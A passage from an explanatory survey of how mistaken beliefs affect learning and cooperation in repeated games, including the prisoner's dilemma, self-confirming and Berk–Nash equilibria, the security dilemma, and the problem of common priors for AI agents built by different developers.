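All of these figures assume that the agent cooperates and so sees how the types respond to cooperation.

### Partners that change type

The standard update assumes that the partner keeps one type throughout. Albrecht and colleagues show how it can fail when the type changes. In their example, the partner's type is redrawn at random each round, with equal probabilities for two types. One type always takes action A and the other always takes action B. Once the agent has seen both actions, it has ruled out both types, so each has a probability of zero and the posterior is undefined. Such switching is plausible, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy allowed for it in earlier experiments with people, who might move between several simple ways of playing.

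The standard rule multiplies the probabilities that a type gave to the partner's observed actions. Albrecht and colleagues also study a rule that adds them, so that one failed prediction no longer eliminates a type. In the example, each type scores 1 in about half the rounds, and the agent correctly concludes that the partner is each type half the time.

But adding can also give the wrong answer about a partner that never changes. Suppose the partner always takes action A, and the agent's list contains this type and one that tosses a coin to choose between A and B. The true type scores 1 every round and the coin-tosser scores 1/2. If the agent starts with equal priors, its probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3 after the first round and never change, although the correct values are 1 and 0. Even after seeing A a million times in a row, the agent predicts A with a probability of only 5/6. With multiplication,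 the coin-tosser's probability would fall below one in a thousand after ten rounds.

The additive rule does learn the right probabilities if, in the long run, the listed types almost never choose the same action and almost never randomise. The usual strategies for the prisoner's dilemma don't meet this condition. Suppose an agent defects in every round against tit for tat, and considers only two types, tit for tat and the unconditional defector, with equal priors. The partner cooperates in the first round, which an unconditional defector would never do, so the standard rule eliminates that type at once. Under the additive rule, both types score 1 in every later round. After ten rounds tit for tat has a score of 10 and the unconditional defector has 9, so the agent still gives the impossible type a probability of 47 percent.

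With several partners, the additive rule can also miss correlations between their types. If exactly one of two partners cooperates in each round, and each cooperates half the time, the rule gives all four combinations of types a probability of 1/4, although two of them never occur. Albrecht and colleagues offer a version that learns combinations of types under the same conditions, but its computation grows exponentially with the number of partners.

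### Accurate forecasts and untested beliefs

Even where the convergence theorem holds, it guarantees only accurate predictions of what will actually happen. Albrecht and colleagues describe two types that both cooperate after the agent cooperates. If the agent defects, one type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. An agent that always cooperates therefore predicts its partner perfectly without ever learning its type.

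The difference can affect what the agent should do. With the payoffs from the earlier sections, a continuation probability of 0.9, and a partner that cooperates until it switches, steady cooperation earns 30 against either type. Constant defection earns about 31.1 against the milder type and 17.3 against the harsher one. An agent that thinks the two equally likely will cooperate, and if its partner is the milder type, it will never find out that it could have earned slightly more by defecting. Experimenting wouldn't settle the question. If the partner defected permanently after the agent's first defection, the odds would move to five to one in favour of the harsher type, and the agent would have no way to learn more.

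Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, defined a general equilibrium concept that allows players to keep wrong beliefs that play never tests. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others would do in every situation. In a self-confirming equilibrium, it is a best response to the player's own beliefs, which have to be right only about situations that play actually reaches. Players may hold different wrong beliefs about other situations, and they have no reason to change them because nothing they observe contradicts them. An agent is in this position if it always defects against suspicious tit for tat because it believes its partner is an unconditional defector.

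Fudenberg and Levine compare this with the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler who has had bad luck with the best machine may sensibly stop playing it and so never learn that it is the best. An agent that is willing to experiment can likewise keep a false belief about its partner, as the pessimist did when it declined the two-round test.

In the second part of their theorem, Kalai and Lehrer show that the players' behaviour eventually follows a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. *Belief Learning* adds the qualification that only the course of play has to match an equilibrium. A player can stay badly wrong forever about how its opponent would respond to actions it never takes. Reaching an equilibrium also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Patient players typically have a huge range of equilibria available, and in the repeated prisoner's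 dilemma, mutual defection in every round is always one of them. An agent can therefore satisfy every condition of the theorem and still lose the 17 it could have earned by getting suspicious tit for tat to cooperate.

Theorists have looked for extra assumptions that would remove such errors. Fudenberg and Levine claimed that under certain conditions on beliefs, a self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved the claim with a counterexample and proved a corrected version. The corrected result doesn't help the pessimist, whose outcome is already a Nash outcome. In a refinement by Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, players use what they know about each other's payoffs to predict how an opponent would react to unexpected moves. This may not help much either, because a partner that expects only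 defection does best to defect, even if it would much prefer mutual cooperation.

### When the list leaves out the true type

If the true type is missing from the agent's list, the convergence theorem no longer applies. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that the Bayesian posterior then tends to settle on the listed hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy.

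The closest hypothesis can still be a poor one. The agent in the earlier example considers only two types, a 90 percent cooperator and a 30 percent cooperator. If its partner actually cooperates 60 percent of the time, the agent becomes almost certain that it faces the 30 percent type, even though the partner is halfway between the two. This happens because each defection is strong evidence against a type that rarely defects. Starting from even odds, the agent reaches 99 percent confidence after about 39 rounds on average. It eventually classifies any partner that cooperates less than about 64 percent of the time as the 30 percent type.

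Esponda and Pouzo (2016) combined this result with choice in a concept they call *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. Each player chooses the best strategy given its belief, and that belief puts all its weight on the least inaccurate model the player considers. The two conditions depend on each other because a player's actions determine what it observes, and those observations determine which model fits best.

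The loop can trap an agent that thinks every partner cooperates at some fixed rate, whatever the agent does. Economists have long studied this kind of learning as *fictitious play*. Defecting is always the better move against such a partner, so the agent defects. A tit-for-tat partner then cooperates once and defects from then on. The agent's estimate of the rate falls towards zero, and its forecasts become almost perfect. With a continuation probability of 0.9, the agent earns 14 instead of 30. More data can't correct the belief, because none of the agent's models includes a partner that responds to what it does.

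Here the wrong model fits what the agent sees, but Albrecht and colleagues also describe *critical* type sets, with which an agent can keep failing even as the evidence contradicts its belief. In one example, an agent must choose the same action as its partner, which alternates left, right, left, right. The only type on the agent's list alternates right, left, right, left. In every round, the agent picks the action it expects from its partner, sees the partner take the opposite one, and expects to succeed next time. Each round contradicts its belief, but there is no other type for the probability to move to. This remains true if the listed type has a small chance of acting out of character, which keeps Bayes' rule well defined, because the only type on a list always has a probability of one.

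A wrong list isn't necessarily critical. Suppose the agent instead lists a type that always goes right and a type that repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half of the time, but both predict right in the second round, so the agent matches its partner by then. More generally, Albrecht and colleagues prove that if the agent's mistaken beliefs leave the probabilities of moving between equivalent situations unchanged, it has the same chance of finishing its task by any deadline as an agent that knows the true types. To avoid critical type sets, they suggest adding a learning model that will eventually match whatever the partner does. An agent can also test its whole list against the partner's moves, as a later section explains.

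### Can an agent both predict well and choose well?

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows that adding more types to the list is only a partial remedy. For any forecasting method, there is a partner that cooperates whenever the method gives cooperation a probability of one half or less, and otherwise defects. The forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points in every round. Whatever prior an agent starts with, there are some partners it can't learn to predict.

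Nachbar's main argument is that the strategies players neglect may include ones that sensible players would choose, not just strange or very complicated ones. His example uses matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Each player believes the opponent will either show heads every time, show tails every time, or toss the coin every time. A player with these beliefs could quickly learn to predict any of the three. But the best plan for such a player is to watch the opponent's first move and then always play whatever beats it, and neither player considers that the opponent might do this.

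If the matcher opens with heads and the mismatcher with tails, the matcher switches to tails because it has seen tails, and the mismatcher stays with tails because it has seen heads. From then on, both show tails and the mismatcher loses every round. The mismatcher has seen heads once and tails ever since, so the only type left on its list is the coin-tosser. It expects to break even in the next round, and no other choice would do better against a coin-tosser.

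Longer lists have the same problem. If each player expects the other to use a strategy that remembers at most the last ten rounds, the best response to that belief needs a longer memory. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) proves that, for a large class of games, no beliefs can meet all three of these conditions: the player learns to predict any opponent whose strategy is on its list, the list is varied enough not to assume coordination in advance, and the list contains a best response to the player's own beliefs.

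The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because it excludes games in which one action is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does. Two fictitious players in that game both defect, so each cooperates at a fixed rate of zero, which the other had considered possible. Their forecasts and choices are consistent, but they never cooperate. The theorem does apply to many other problems of cooperation, such as when two partners want to meet but prefer different places.

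Norman replies that Nachbar demands too much. Part of Nachbar's proof relies on an opponent whose behaviour ruins the player's plan, and in many games such an opponent would also ruin its own payoff. A player facing a rational opponent need not predict behaviour that no rational opponent would choose. Norman therefore requires only that players can learn the play that results when both choose well. With this weaker requirement, the conflict disappears in many coordination games. It remains in matching pennies, where the opponent gains by spoiling the player's plan, and it can return when players are very impatient.

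*Belief Learning* adds that the impossibility concerns what a consistent Bayesian model can contain, not whether play settles down. Some versions of fictitious play reach equilibrium in many games even though the players' beliefs about each other are false. The Alignment Forum post *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests another way around the impossibility, a theory called infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent can hold partial models and doesn't need a complete description of its partner. For an agent deciding whether to cooperate, the most useful point seems to be Norman's, that a prior can safely neglect partners that would hurt themselves by acting as they do, though the agent still has to be right about what its partners want.

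### Beliefs that merge different situations

An agent can also have plenty of evidence but lose the important part by summarising it. *Machine-Learning to Trust* (Spiegler, 2025) models players who form beliefs by trading accuracy against simplicity, as many machine-learning programs do. In each period, a new player decides whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers its payoff by $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, and the next player's cooperation raises it by 1. Each player sees only the previous player's action. A player is therefore willing to cooperate only if it believes that doing so raises the next player's probability of cooperating by at least $\theta$.

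Players with accurate beliefs can sustain full cooperation. Everyone cooperates with probability 1 after cooperation and with probability $1-\theta$ after a defection. These probabilities differ by exactly $\theta$, which is enough to make cooperating worthwhile.

Spiegler's players instead sort past situations into categories and expect the average behaviour of each category. They choose the categories that minimise the average squared forecasting error plus a charge $c$ for every category. If they put "after cooperation" and "after defection" into one category, they conclude that their own action makes no difference, and they defect. Let $r$ be the long-run share of players who cooperate. Keeping the two situations apart is worth the extra charge only if

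$$r(1-r)\,\theta^2 \ge c.$$

When nearly everyone cooperates, $1-r$ is close to zero and the condition fails. Defections are then so rare that giving them a separate category hardly improves the forecasts. But the response to defection makes cooperation worthwhile, so a very high rate of cooperation removes the incentive to cooperate.

With $c = 0.05$ and a cooperation cost of 0.8, the highest share of cooperators that the beliefs can sustain is about 91 percent. This share falls to 72 percent at a cost of 0.5, and cooperation is impossible at a cost of 0.4. Lower costs make cooperation harder to sustain in this model because a small cost requires only a small difference in how the next player responds, and simple beliefs leave out small differences.

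The problem gets worse when the cost varies between games, because players may then also merge situations with different costs. For a given $c$, the overall share of cooperation falls towards zero as the number of possible costs grows. If $c$ is 0.01, cooperation can generally survive at no more than three cost levels, however many there are.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to other settings. Full cooperation in Spiegler's benchmark requires players who remember one action, are exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and randomise in exact proportions. Spiegler acknowledges this limitation. He also shows that the charge $c$ can represent noise in a limited sample, in which case more data would reduce it. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on those details. A learner that tries to forecast well on average gains little from getting rare situations right, and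 cooperation may depend on those situations.

### Losses in the first rounds

The convergence theorems describe what happens eventually, but most games may end before then. With a continuation probability of 0.9, a game has a 17 percent chance of lasting beyond round 17, which is about when a prior of one in a million reaches even odds in the earlier example. On average, 83 percent of the game's payoff opportunities come in those first 17 rounds. A prior of 1 percent reaches even odds after about six rounds, when 47 percent of the opportunities have passed. Neither Kalai and Lehrer's theorem nor its extension bounds the agent's losses before convergence.

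The limit on total forecasting error derived above doesn't provide one either, because it counts errors without regard to how much payoff each one loses. The agent that opens by defecting against grim trigger loses 16 even if it predicts every later move correctly.

Longer games make early mistakes less important only if the agent can undo them. An agent that opens with defection against tit for tat loses 0.7 out of a possible 30 points when the continuation probability is 0.9, and 0.97 out of a possible 300 when it is 0.99. Against grim trigger, an agent that opens the same way loses 16 points at 0.9 and 196 at 0.99.

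## When both sides misjudge each other

So far, only one side has held a false belief, and its partner has followed a fixed strategy. If both sides act on their beliefs, each one's mistake changes the behaviour the other is trying to predict.

Suppose two agents would each cooperate with a reciprocator, but each gives the other only a 4 percent chance of playing grim trigger and a 96 percent chance of being an unconditional defector. The continuation probability is 0.9. Because 4 percent is below the 1/17 threshold for cooperating, both open with defection. Grim trigger never opens that way, so each agent takes the other's move as proof that it faces a defector and keeps defecting. Each gets an expected payoff of 10, while mutual cooperation would have given each 30.

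By the definition of loss used so far, neither agent has lost anything, because its partner defects in every round, and against such a partner constant defection earns 10 and conditional cooperation 9. The two beliefs together cause the shortfall of 20. Whether one agent could establish cooperation by cooperating in the first round depends on its partner's type set. If the partner's set contains only grim trigger and the unconditional defector, the partner will conclude that it has betrayed a grim-trigger player and will keep defecting. If the set contains tit for tat instead of grim trigger, the partner will cooperate from the second round on, and the first agent can earn 27 by cooperating throughout.

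### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) separates three kinds of ignorance that can bring two sides into conflict. *Mistrust* is uncertainty about the other side's preferences or capabilities, as with the two agents above. *Misperception* is imperfect observation of the other side's actions. *Misunderstanding* is uncertainty about what the other side has seen, or about how much it now trusts.

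Their basic model is the security dilemma, which scholars of international relations use to explain wars that neither side wanted. Each player chooses a peaceful or a hostile action. Normal players prefer peace if the other side is peaceful too, but any opponent may be a bad player, who is always hostile. A normal player gets 1 from mutual peace and 0 from mutual hostility. It gets $s$, which is less than 1, if it is hostile to a peaceful opponent, and $-r$ if it is peaceful and its opponent is hostile. If normal opponents choose peace, a normal player should do the same as long as its probability $\mu$ of facing a bad player satisfies

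$$\mu \le \frac{1-s}{1-s+r}.$$

The two agents at the start of this section play such a game. If we rescale their payoffs so that 30 becomes 1 and 10 becomes 0, we get $s = 0.2$ and $r = 0.05$. The cutoff is then 16/17, which is the 1/17 threshold restated as a level of distrust.

Peace requires trust on both sides. Suppose everyone knows that player 1 is normal, but player 1 puts the chance that player 2 is bad above the cutoff. Player 1 will be hostile, and player 2, knowing this, will be hostile too, even though it has no doubts about player 1's character. Low mistrust doesn't guarantee peace. When both sides move at once, mutual hostility is always an equilibrium, because a player who expects hostility does best to be hostile.

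Misperception matters once players respond to each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky let one player move first and the other reply, and the second player mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one with a small probability. The players repeat the game, taking turns moving first. Suppose $s = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, each side starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the other is bad, and 5 percent of peaceful moves look hostile. A player moving first will then choose peace if it puts that chance below about 47 percent. Seeing one apparently hostile move raises the other side's estimate from 10 to 69 percent, so a single error is enough to start a conflict between two normal players.

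How long the conflict lasts depends on what each side knows about the other's perceptions. If both sides can see when a misperception happens, peace returns. Player 1 knows that player 2 misread its peaceful move, so it understands why player 2 has turned hostile and does not become more fearful. It keeps making peaceful moves until player 2 reads one correctly. A bad player would never make such a move, so player 2 then knows player 1 is normal.

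If perceptions are private, the same error can cause permanent conflict. Player 2 misreads the first move and opens the second round with hostility. Player 1 doesn't know about the error. It allows for the chance that one side has misread the other, but its fear still rises to 53 percent, above the cutoff, so it turns hostile too. From then on, normal and bad players behave alike, so neither side's moves reveal anything about its type, and neither side's fear changes. The conflict requires misunderstanding as well as misperception, because player 1 would have excused player 2's hostility if it had known the cause.

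Short memories produce a third pattern, in which groups cycle between conflict and peace. In this model, each side is a line of generations, and each generation knows only what the other side did the last time that side moved first. After enough rounds, a conflict is weak evidence about the other side, because an accident at any point could have started it, so a new generation risks a peaceful move. In the numerical example this happens every three rounds, and two normal groups have some hostility in about 10 percent of rounds. If the rate of misperception falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, the groups restart only every twelve rounds, and the share of rounds with hostility falls only to about 6 percent. When errors are rarer, apparent hostility is stronger evidence of bad character, so the conflicts that errors cause last longer, and the share doesn't approach zero however rare the errors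 become.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky illustrate the cycles with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from 1851 until a power-sharing agreement in 1957. In their account, hard-line leaders such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez arranged the agreement, so peace didn't result from either side softening its preferences. The example fits the pattern but doesn't test the model against other explanations. As evidence that distrust feeds conflict, they cite DellaVigna and colleagues' finding that Croatian villages within reach of Serbian radio voted more for extreme nationalist parties.

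The permanent traps also depend on the players caring only about the current round, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume in order to exclude deliberate experiments. A patient player has a reason to test its opponent, as in the two-round test described earlier. Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss a two-round model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd in which normal players can cooperate from the start, even though their mistrust would prevent peace in a single round. They can do so because an early peaceful move may make later cooperation possible.

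### Not knowing how much the other side trusts

In the security dilemma, each player knows how much the other mistrusts it. Lukyanov and Li (2025), in *Belief Diversity and Cooperation*, study what happens when players don't know this. Two players play a modified prisoner's dilemma once. *Honest* players always cooperate, while *strategic* players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A strategic player who defects on a strategic cooperator gets $b$, which is more than 1. If the cooperator is honest, the defector also suffers a moral cost $m$, which is large enough that cooperating would have been better. A player who cooperates with a defector loses an amount that only the cooperator knows in advance.

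Lukyanov and Li compare two situations. With *common beliefs*, both players assign the same probability to the other being honest, and both know this. With *diverse beliefs*, each player knows only its own probability and considers a range of values possible for the other's. The table shows how many strategic players cooperate when $b = 3$, $m = 5$, and the private losses and possible beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

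| Both players' belief that the other is honest | Both know they share this belief | Neither knows the other's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% cooperate | None cooperate |
| 36% | 75% cooperate | All cooperate |

Uncertainty about the partner's belief therefore hurts cooperation when trust is low and helps it when trust is fairly high. The switch comes at about 34 percent here. Lukyanov and Li prove that there is exactly one switching point when losses and beliefs are evenly spread and $b$ is at least 2. When trust is very high, everyone cooperates in both situations.

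This happens because, with these payoffs, defecting on a strategic cooperator gains 2, while cooperating with a defector loses at most 1, so a strategic player is less willing to cooperate the more it expects strategic partners to cooperate. When it doesn't know its partner's belief, it expects the average, which is that two thirds of strategic players cooperate. Each player expects far less cooperation than that if both know that trust is only 20 percent, and so is less tempted to defect than if both know that trust is 36 percent, when each expects more cooperation than the average.

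One player's optimism can backfire. Suppose both players think the other has a 30 percent chance of being honest, and each knows the other thinks so. Then 52 percent of strategic players cooperate. If one player's belief rises to 45 percent and the other finds out, the optimist will always cooperate and a strategic partner will always defect. In this model, an agent can therefore gain by hiding how much it trusts a doubtful partner. This result depends on temptation being larger than fear. It doesn't occur in the security dilemma, where a normal player always prefers to answer peace with peace.

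### Small errors that grow

Players may also assume, without noticing, that the other side sees things as they do, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others* (Murooka and Yamamoto, 2025) shows that this can stop two people from learning something either could easily have learned if they had understood each other's views.

In the main example, two players work on a joint project and each privately decides how much to shirk. Each unit of shirking lowers the project's output by an unknown amount $\theta$, which lies between 0.7 and 0.9; its true value is 0.8. A player who thinks $\theta$ is $t$ does best to shirk by $1 - t$. After each round, both players see the output with some random noise and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

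Now suppose that player 1 believes the value is 0.78, player 2 believes it is 0.82, and each assumes the other agrees. Player 1 shirks by 0.22 and expects player 2 to do the same, for a total of 0.44. But player 2 shirks by only 0.18, so the true total is 0.40, and output falls by $0.8 \times 0.40 = 0.32$ on average. Player 1 attributes this drop to 0.44 units of shirking and infers a value of about 0.73. Player 2 attributes it to the 0.36 units it expected and infers about 0.89. Both estimates have moved further from the true value of 0.8, in opposite directions, so the next round's predictions will be worse.

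Murooka and Yamamoto create the initial difference by making one player slightly overconfident about the team's ability. They prove that however slight the overconfidence is, the players' beliefs have zero probability of settling near the truth. The beliefs drift to opposite ends of the range, where one player shirks three times as much as the other. Learning fails even if the players slightly underestimate their differences rather than ignore them completely. It can also fail if the players judge their ability correctly but start with different priors about $\theta$ and don't realise it. But if both know about the overconfidence, they learn approximately the right value.

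Murooka and Yamamoto are more confident that beliefs move away from the truth than that they stay at the extremes, because at the extremes both players keep seeing output they didn't expect, and real people might eventually question their assumptions. Neither player considers that their partner might reason from different beliefs, so the types they consider possible don't include the partner's correct type. Evidence that would correct an ordinary wrong prior therefore makes their estimates worse.

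### Can experience replace a common prior?

Economists usually defend the assumption of similar priors by arguing that shared experience will remove disagreements, as Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) note in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*. Nyarko (1998) partly supports this argument in *Bayesian learning and convergence to Nash equilibria without common priors*, proving that even when players start with different priors, their beliefs about the future of the game approach an equilibrium. The result requires that no player rules out anything that can happen, and that each player's beliefs about the others do not depend on its own type. The equilibrium may be only *subjective*, which means players can still disagree about what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

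The theorem concerns beliefs, and actual play may look quite different. In Nyarko's example, two players each get 1 if they choose matching actions and 0 otherwise. Each privately receives an endless list of coin tosses and follows it, playing one action for heads and the other for tails. Each knows that the other does this, so each correctly expects the other to play each action with probability one half. These beliefs form an equilibrium, since no choice does better than any other against a coin toss. But the players keep failing to match in half of all rounds, so they average 0.5 when they could get 1. Their beliefs are already correct, so they need a way to coordinate rather than better learning.

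Dekel and colleagues ask whether differing priors can survive learning. In one of their examples, two players bet on whether a third will go left or right. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one pays 0, and not betting pays 0.75. The third player goes each way half the time, but one bettor is 90 percent sure of left and the other is 90 percent sure of right. Both bet, expecting 0.9, and both earn 0.5 on average. In the terms used earlier, each has a misestimate of 0.4 and a loss of 0.25. This is a Nash equilibrium for players with those priors, but if they see what the third player does, they will learn the true frequency and stop betting.

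Dekel and colleagues conclude that learning rarely justifies a Nash equilibrium when players lack a common prior. Observations that are informative enough to teach players each other's strategies also tend to correct their priors. Dekel and colleagues describe exceptions in which people see actions but never find out whether those actions were right. Jurors may learn how other jurors vote without discovering which defendants were guilty, so they can go on disagreeing about what the evidence proves. The two mistrustful agents are a different kind of exception, because they see every move and payoff but their beliefs are self-confirming, as described in the previous section.

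### Agents built by different developers

The common-prior assumption becomes a design question when people build the agents. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, considers several developers who each release an AI system to act for them over a long period. Clifton sees two problems that remain even if the developers agree on how to weigh each other's interests. The *equilibrium selection problem* is that many equilibria may serve the agreed goal, and agents that follow different ones can do arbitrarily badly. The agents may also start with different priors about each other's private information, and the need to choose among these is the *prior selection problem*. Even AI systems with exactly the same objective can fail to coordinate, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats such failures as a separate category of risk.

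In Clifton's example, one agent, the Threatener, demands resources from another, the Target, and may or may not be able to commit itself to carrying out a threat if the Target refuses. Suppose the Target loses 10 by giving in and 50 if the threat is carried out. It should then give in if it thinks the commitment is more than 20 percent likely to be real. The Target's estimate is 10 percent, but the Threatener thinks that the Target's estimate is 30 percent. The Threatener therefore commits itself, expecting the Target to give in, but the Target refuses. The Threatener then carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. Either estimate might have been reasonable, because private information of this kind is hard to learn from observation.

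If both agents used the same probability and knew that they did, the Threatener would never carry out a threat. At 10 percent, it would expect a refusal and make no threat. At 30 percent, it would make the threat and the Target would pay. Clifton therefore proposes that developers coordinate on priors. They could build a single agent together, or agree on the complete design of their separate agents. Less demandingly, they could agree only on a procedure for the most dangerous encounters. For example, the agents could adopt whichever probability best fits the data both have seen, by a measure their developers chose in advance.

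Agreeing on a prior still leaves a conflict of interest, because the choice of prior determines who gains. In the example, the Target pays 10 if the agents settle on 30 percent and nothing if they settle on 10 percent. Clifton recognizes part of this difficulty and warns against simply averaging the agents' reported beliefs, since the Target would understate its own. It is also unsettled when an agent should agree to replace its belief with a common one.

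One reader of Clifton's post raised more basic objections, arguing that developers who could coordinate fully on priors could just deploy one agent, and that the real problem is the broader one of not knowing enough about one's partner. The same reader worried that solutions designed for ideally rational agents would fail with real ones. Another reader replied that developers might be able to agree on a few important matters even if they couldn't settle every situation in advance. This seems a fair defence of the limited procedure, but not of complete coordination. Agents also need some protection in case coordination on priors fails.

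DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) offer this kind of protection in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Two AI assistants have to choose a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. If each is confident that the other will yield, both insist on their favourite slot and the meeting never happens.

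The proposed solution is to add a renegotiation clause to each assistant's program. Each program reads the other's code and works out what would happen if both insisted. If the result is bad for both, and both programs contain a clause that replaces it with the same better outcome, they switch to that outcome, which here could be slot 3. Otherwise they act as they would have without the clause. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players are willing to add such clauses even when their beliefs about each other are wrong, provided they are sure the other side won't punish them for it and they prefer to renegotiate when they expect the same payoff either way. An outcome is efficient if no alternative makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Under similar assumptions, each player gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome that is worst for it, which in this example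 is a payoff of 1.

The method makes a mistaken belief less harmful without correcting it. It guarantees each employer only 1, half of the 2 each would average if the assistants tossed a coin between slots 1 and 2. The method also requires programs that can read each other's code and recognise a renegotiation clause, which DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation.

### When a generous mistake helps both sides

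False beliefs can also make both sides better off. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) is the classic case. It studies games with a known last round, where cooperation should be impossible between players who are rational and know it of each other. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round. Nothing they do earlier can change that, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

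If one player believes there is a small chance that the other can only play tit for tat, a rational partner has a reason to imitate tit for tat. If the partner defects after the first player has cooperated, it reveals that it is rational, and both defect from then on. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this betrayal earns at most 4 more than mutual defection would have, however many rounds are left. The value of continuing to cooperate grows with the number of rounds left, so betrayal early in a long game earns less than cooperation.

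Kreps and colleagues calculate how early is early enough. If the believed chance of tit for tat is $q$, neither player defects with these payoffs while more than

$$\frac{6}{q} + 3$$

rounds remain. This applies to every equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. At 4 percent, the limit is 153 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the players therefore cooperate for at least the first 847 and earn at least 2,541 each, compared with 1,000 each if they always defected. Kreps and colleagues note that the bound is loose, so cooperation may last much longer.

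If the partner is in fact rational, the true chance that it is a tit-for-tat player is zero. The first player's belief is then too generous, and both players benefit from it. The partner may betray the first player near the end, but that loss is small compared with what the first player has already gained.

The agents at the start of this section also believed they had a 4 percent chance of meeting a reciprocator, but they never cooperated because they expected the other 96 percent to be unconditional defectors. In Kreps and colleagues' model, the other 96 percent are rational players with a reason to behave like reciprocators for most of the game. A small probability of meeting a reciprocator can therefore support cooperation if the other types stand to gain by imitating one.

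Cooperation doesn't require the first player to hold the generous belief. Suppose the first player knows that its partner is rational, but the partner isn't sure the first player knows this. The partner will still imitate tit for tat in the hope of deceiving the first player, who will pretend to be deceived because it gains too. Cooperation can survive further layers of uncertainty about what each player knows, as long as the partner's rationality isn't common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

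Andreoni and Miller tested the model in an experiment and reported that it seemed to predict behaviour well. But the model's result depends on which generous belief the players hold. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who suspect that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation more than exploiting a cooperator. If only one player has this suspicion, both defect throughout. If both have it, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but only if each also expects the other to cooperate. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

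## Simulations with programmed agents

The convergence theorems put no limit on how much an agent loses before its beliefs become accurate. Simulations can measure that loss because a researcher can replay the same game against the same partner and change only the agent's prior. The 2015 study of priors by Albrecht and colleagues, the source of the loss matrix described earlier, was the first comprehensive attempt to do this.

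### How the agent decides

The agent in the study is Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2013) introduced in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*. "Ad hoc" means the agent has no prior arrangement with its partner. HBA is the algorithm outlined in the first section. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, works through the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected payoff under those beliefs. It looks ahead only a fixed number of rounds, called the planning horizon, and assumes it will choose its best move at every later point. It breaks ties at random.

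In a later version, Albrecht and colleagues also let the agent work out how its beliefs would change along each imagined sequence, so it can recognise the value of a move that would reveal its partner's type. Looking ahead takes a lot of computation. If both players have two actions, each extra round multiplies the number of possible futures by four, giving 1,024 over five rounds and more than a million over ten. In practice, HBA has to ignore everything beyond some horizon.

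### The design of the study

Albrecht and colleagues used a standard collection of 78 games in which two players each have two actions and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. Both players prefer the same outcome in 21 of these games, but not in the other 57, which include the prisoner's dilemma.

HBA always had a list of ten types that included its partner's true type. Three methods generated the types. The first produced *leaders*, which aim for a particular sequence of joint actions and punish deviations; *followers*, which aim for such a sequence but don't punish; and *triggers*, which punish forever. The second evolved decision trees that respond to the other player's last three moves. The third evolved small neural networks that choose moves at random, with probabilities that depend on the last two rounds.

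The study compared ten ways of setting the prior:

| Prior | Which types get more weight |
|---|---|
| Uniform | None: all ten are equally likely |
| Random | A random half; each of the others gets 0.0001 |
| Utility | Those against which HBA can earn the most |
| Stackelberg | Those that earn the most themselves when HBA plays its best reply |
| Welfare | Those with the highest sum of the two payoffs |
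| Fairness | Those with the highest product of the two payoffs |
| Four loss-minimising priors | Whatever minimises the worst expected loss in one of the four quantities above |

The utility prior and the three below it are very lopsided because they use the relevant payoff over the first five rounds, raised to the tenth power. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, the best reply to grim trigger earns 17 in five rounds, and the best reply to an unconditional defector earns 5. Under the utility prior, grim trigger would therefore be about 200,000 times as likely as the defector.

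HBA played each game ten times against each of three kinds of opponent. The first was a randomly generated type, which it played for 100 rounds. The second was a fictitious player, which counts how often HBA plays each action. The third was a conditioned fictitious player, which keeps separate counts for each outcome of the previous round. Games against the two fictitious players lasted 10,000 rounds.

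### Why the prior mattered after the agent knew the type

HBA usually identified its opponent in under 20 rounds. The prior still affected HBA's payoffs long afterwards, because the prior had changed its first moves and so the opponent's responses. Albrecht and colleagues found this with every method of generating types, against every kind of opponent, and in games with and without a conflict of interest.

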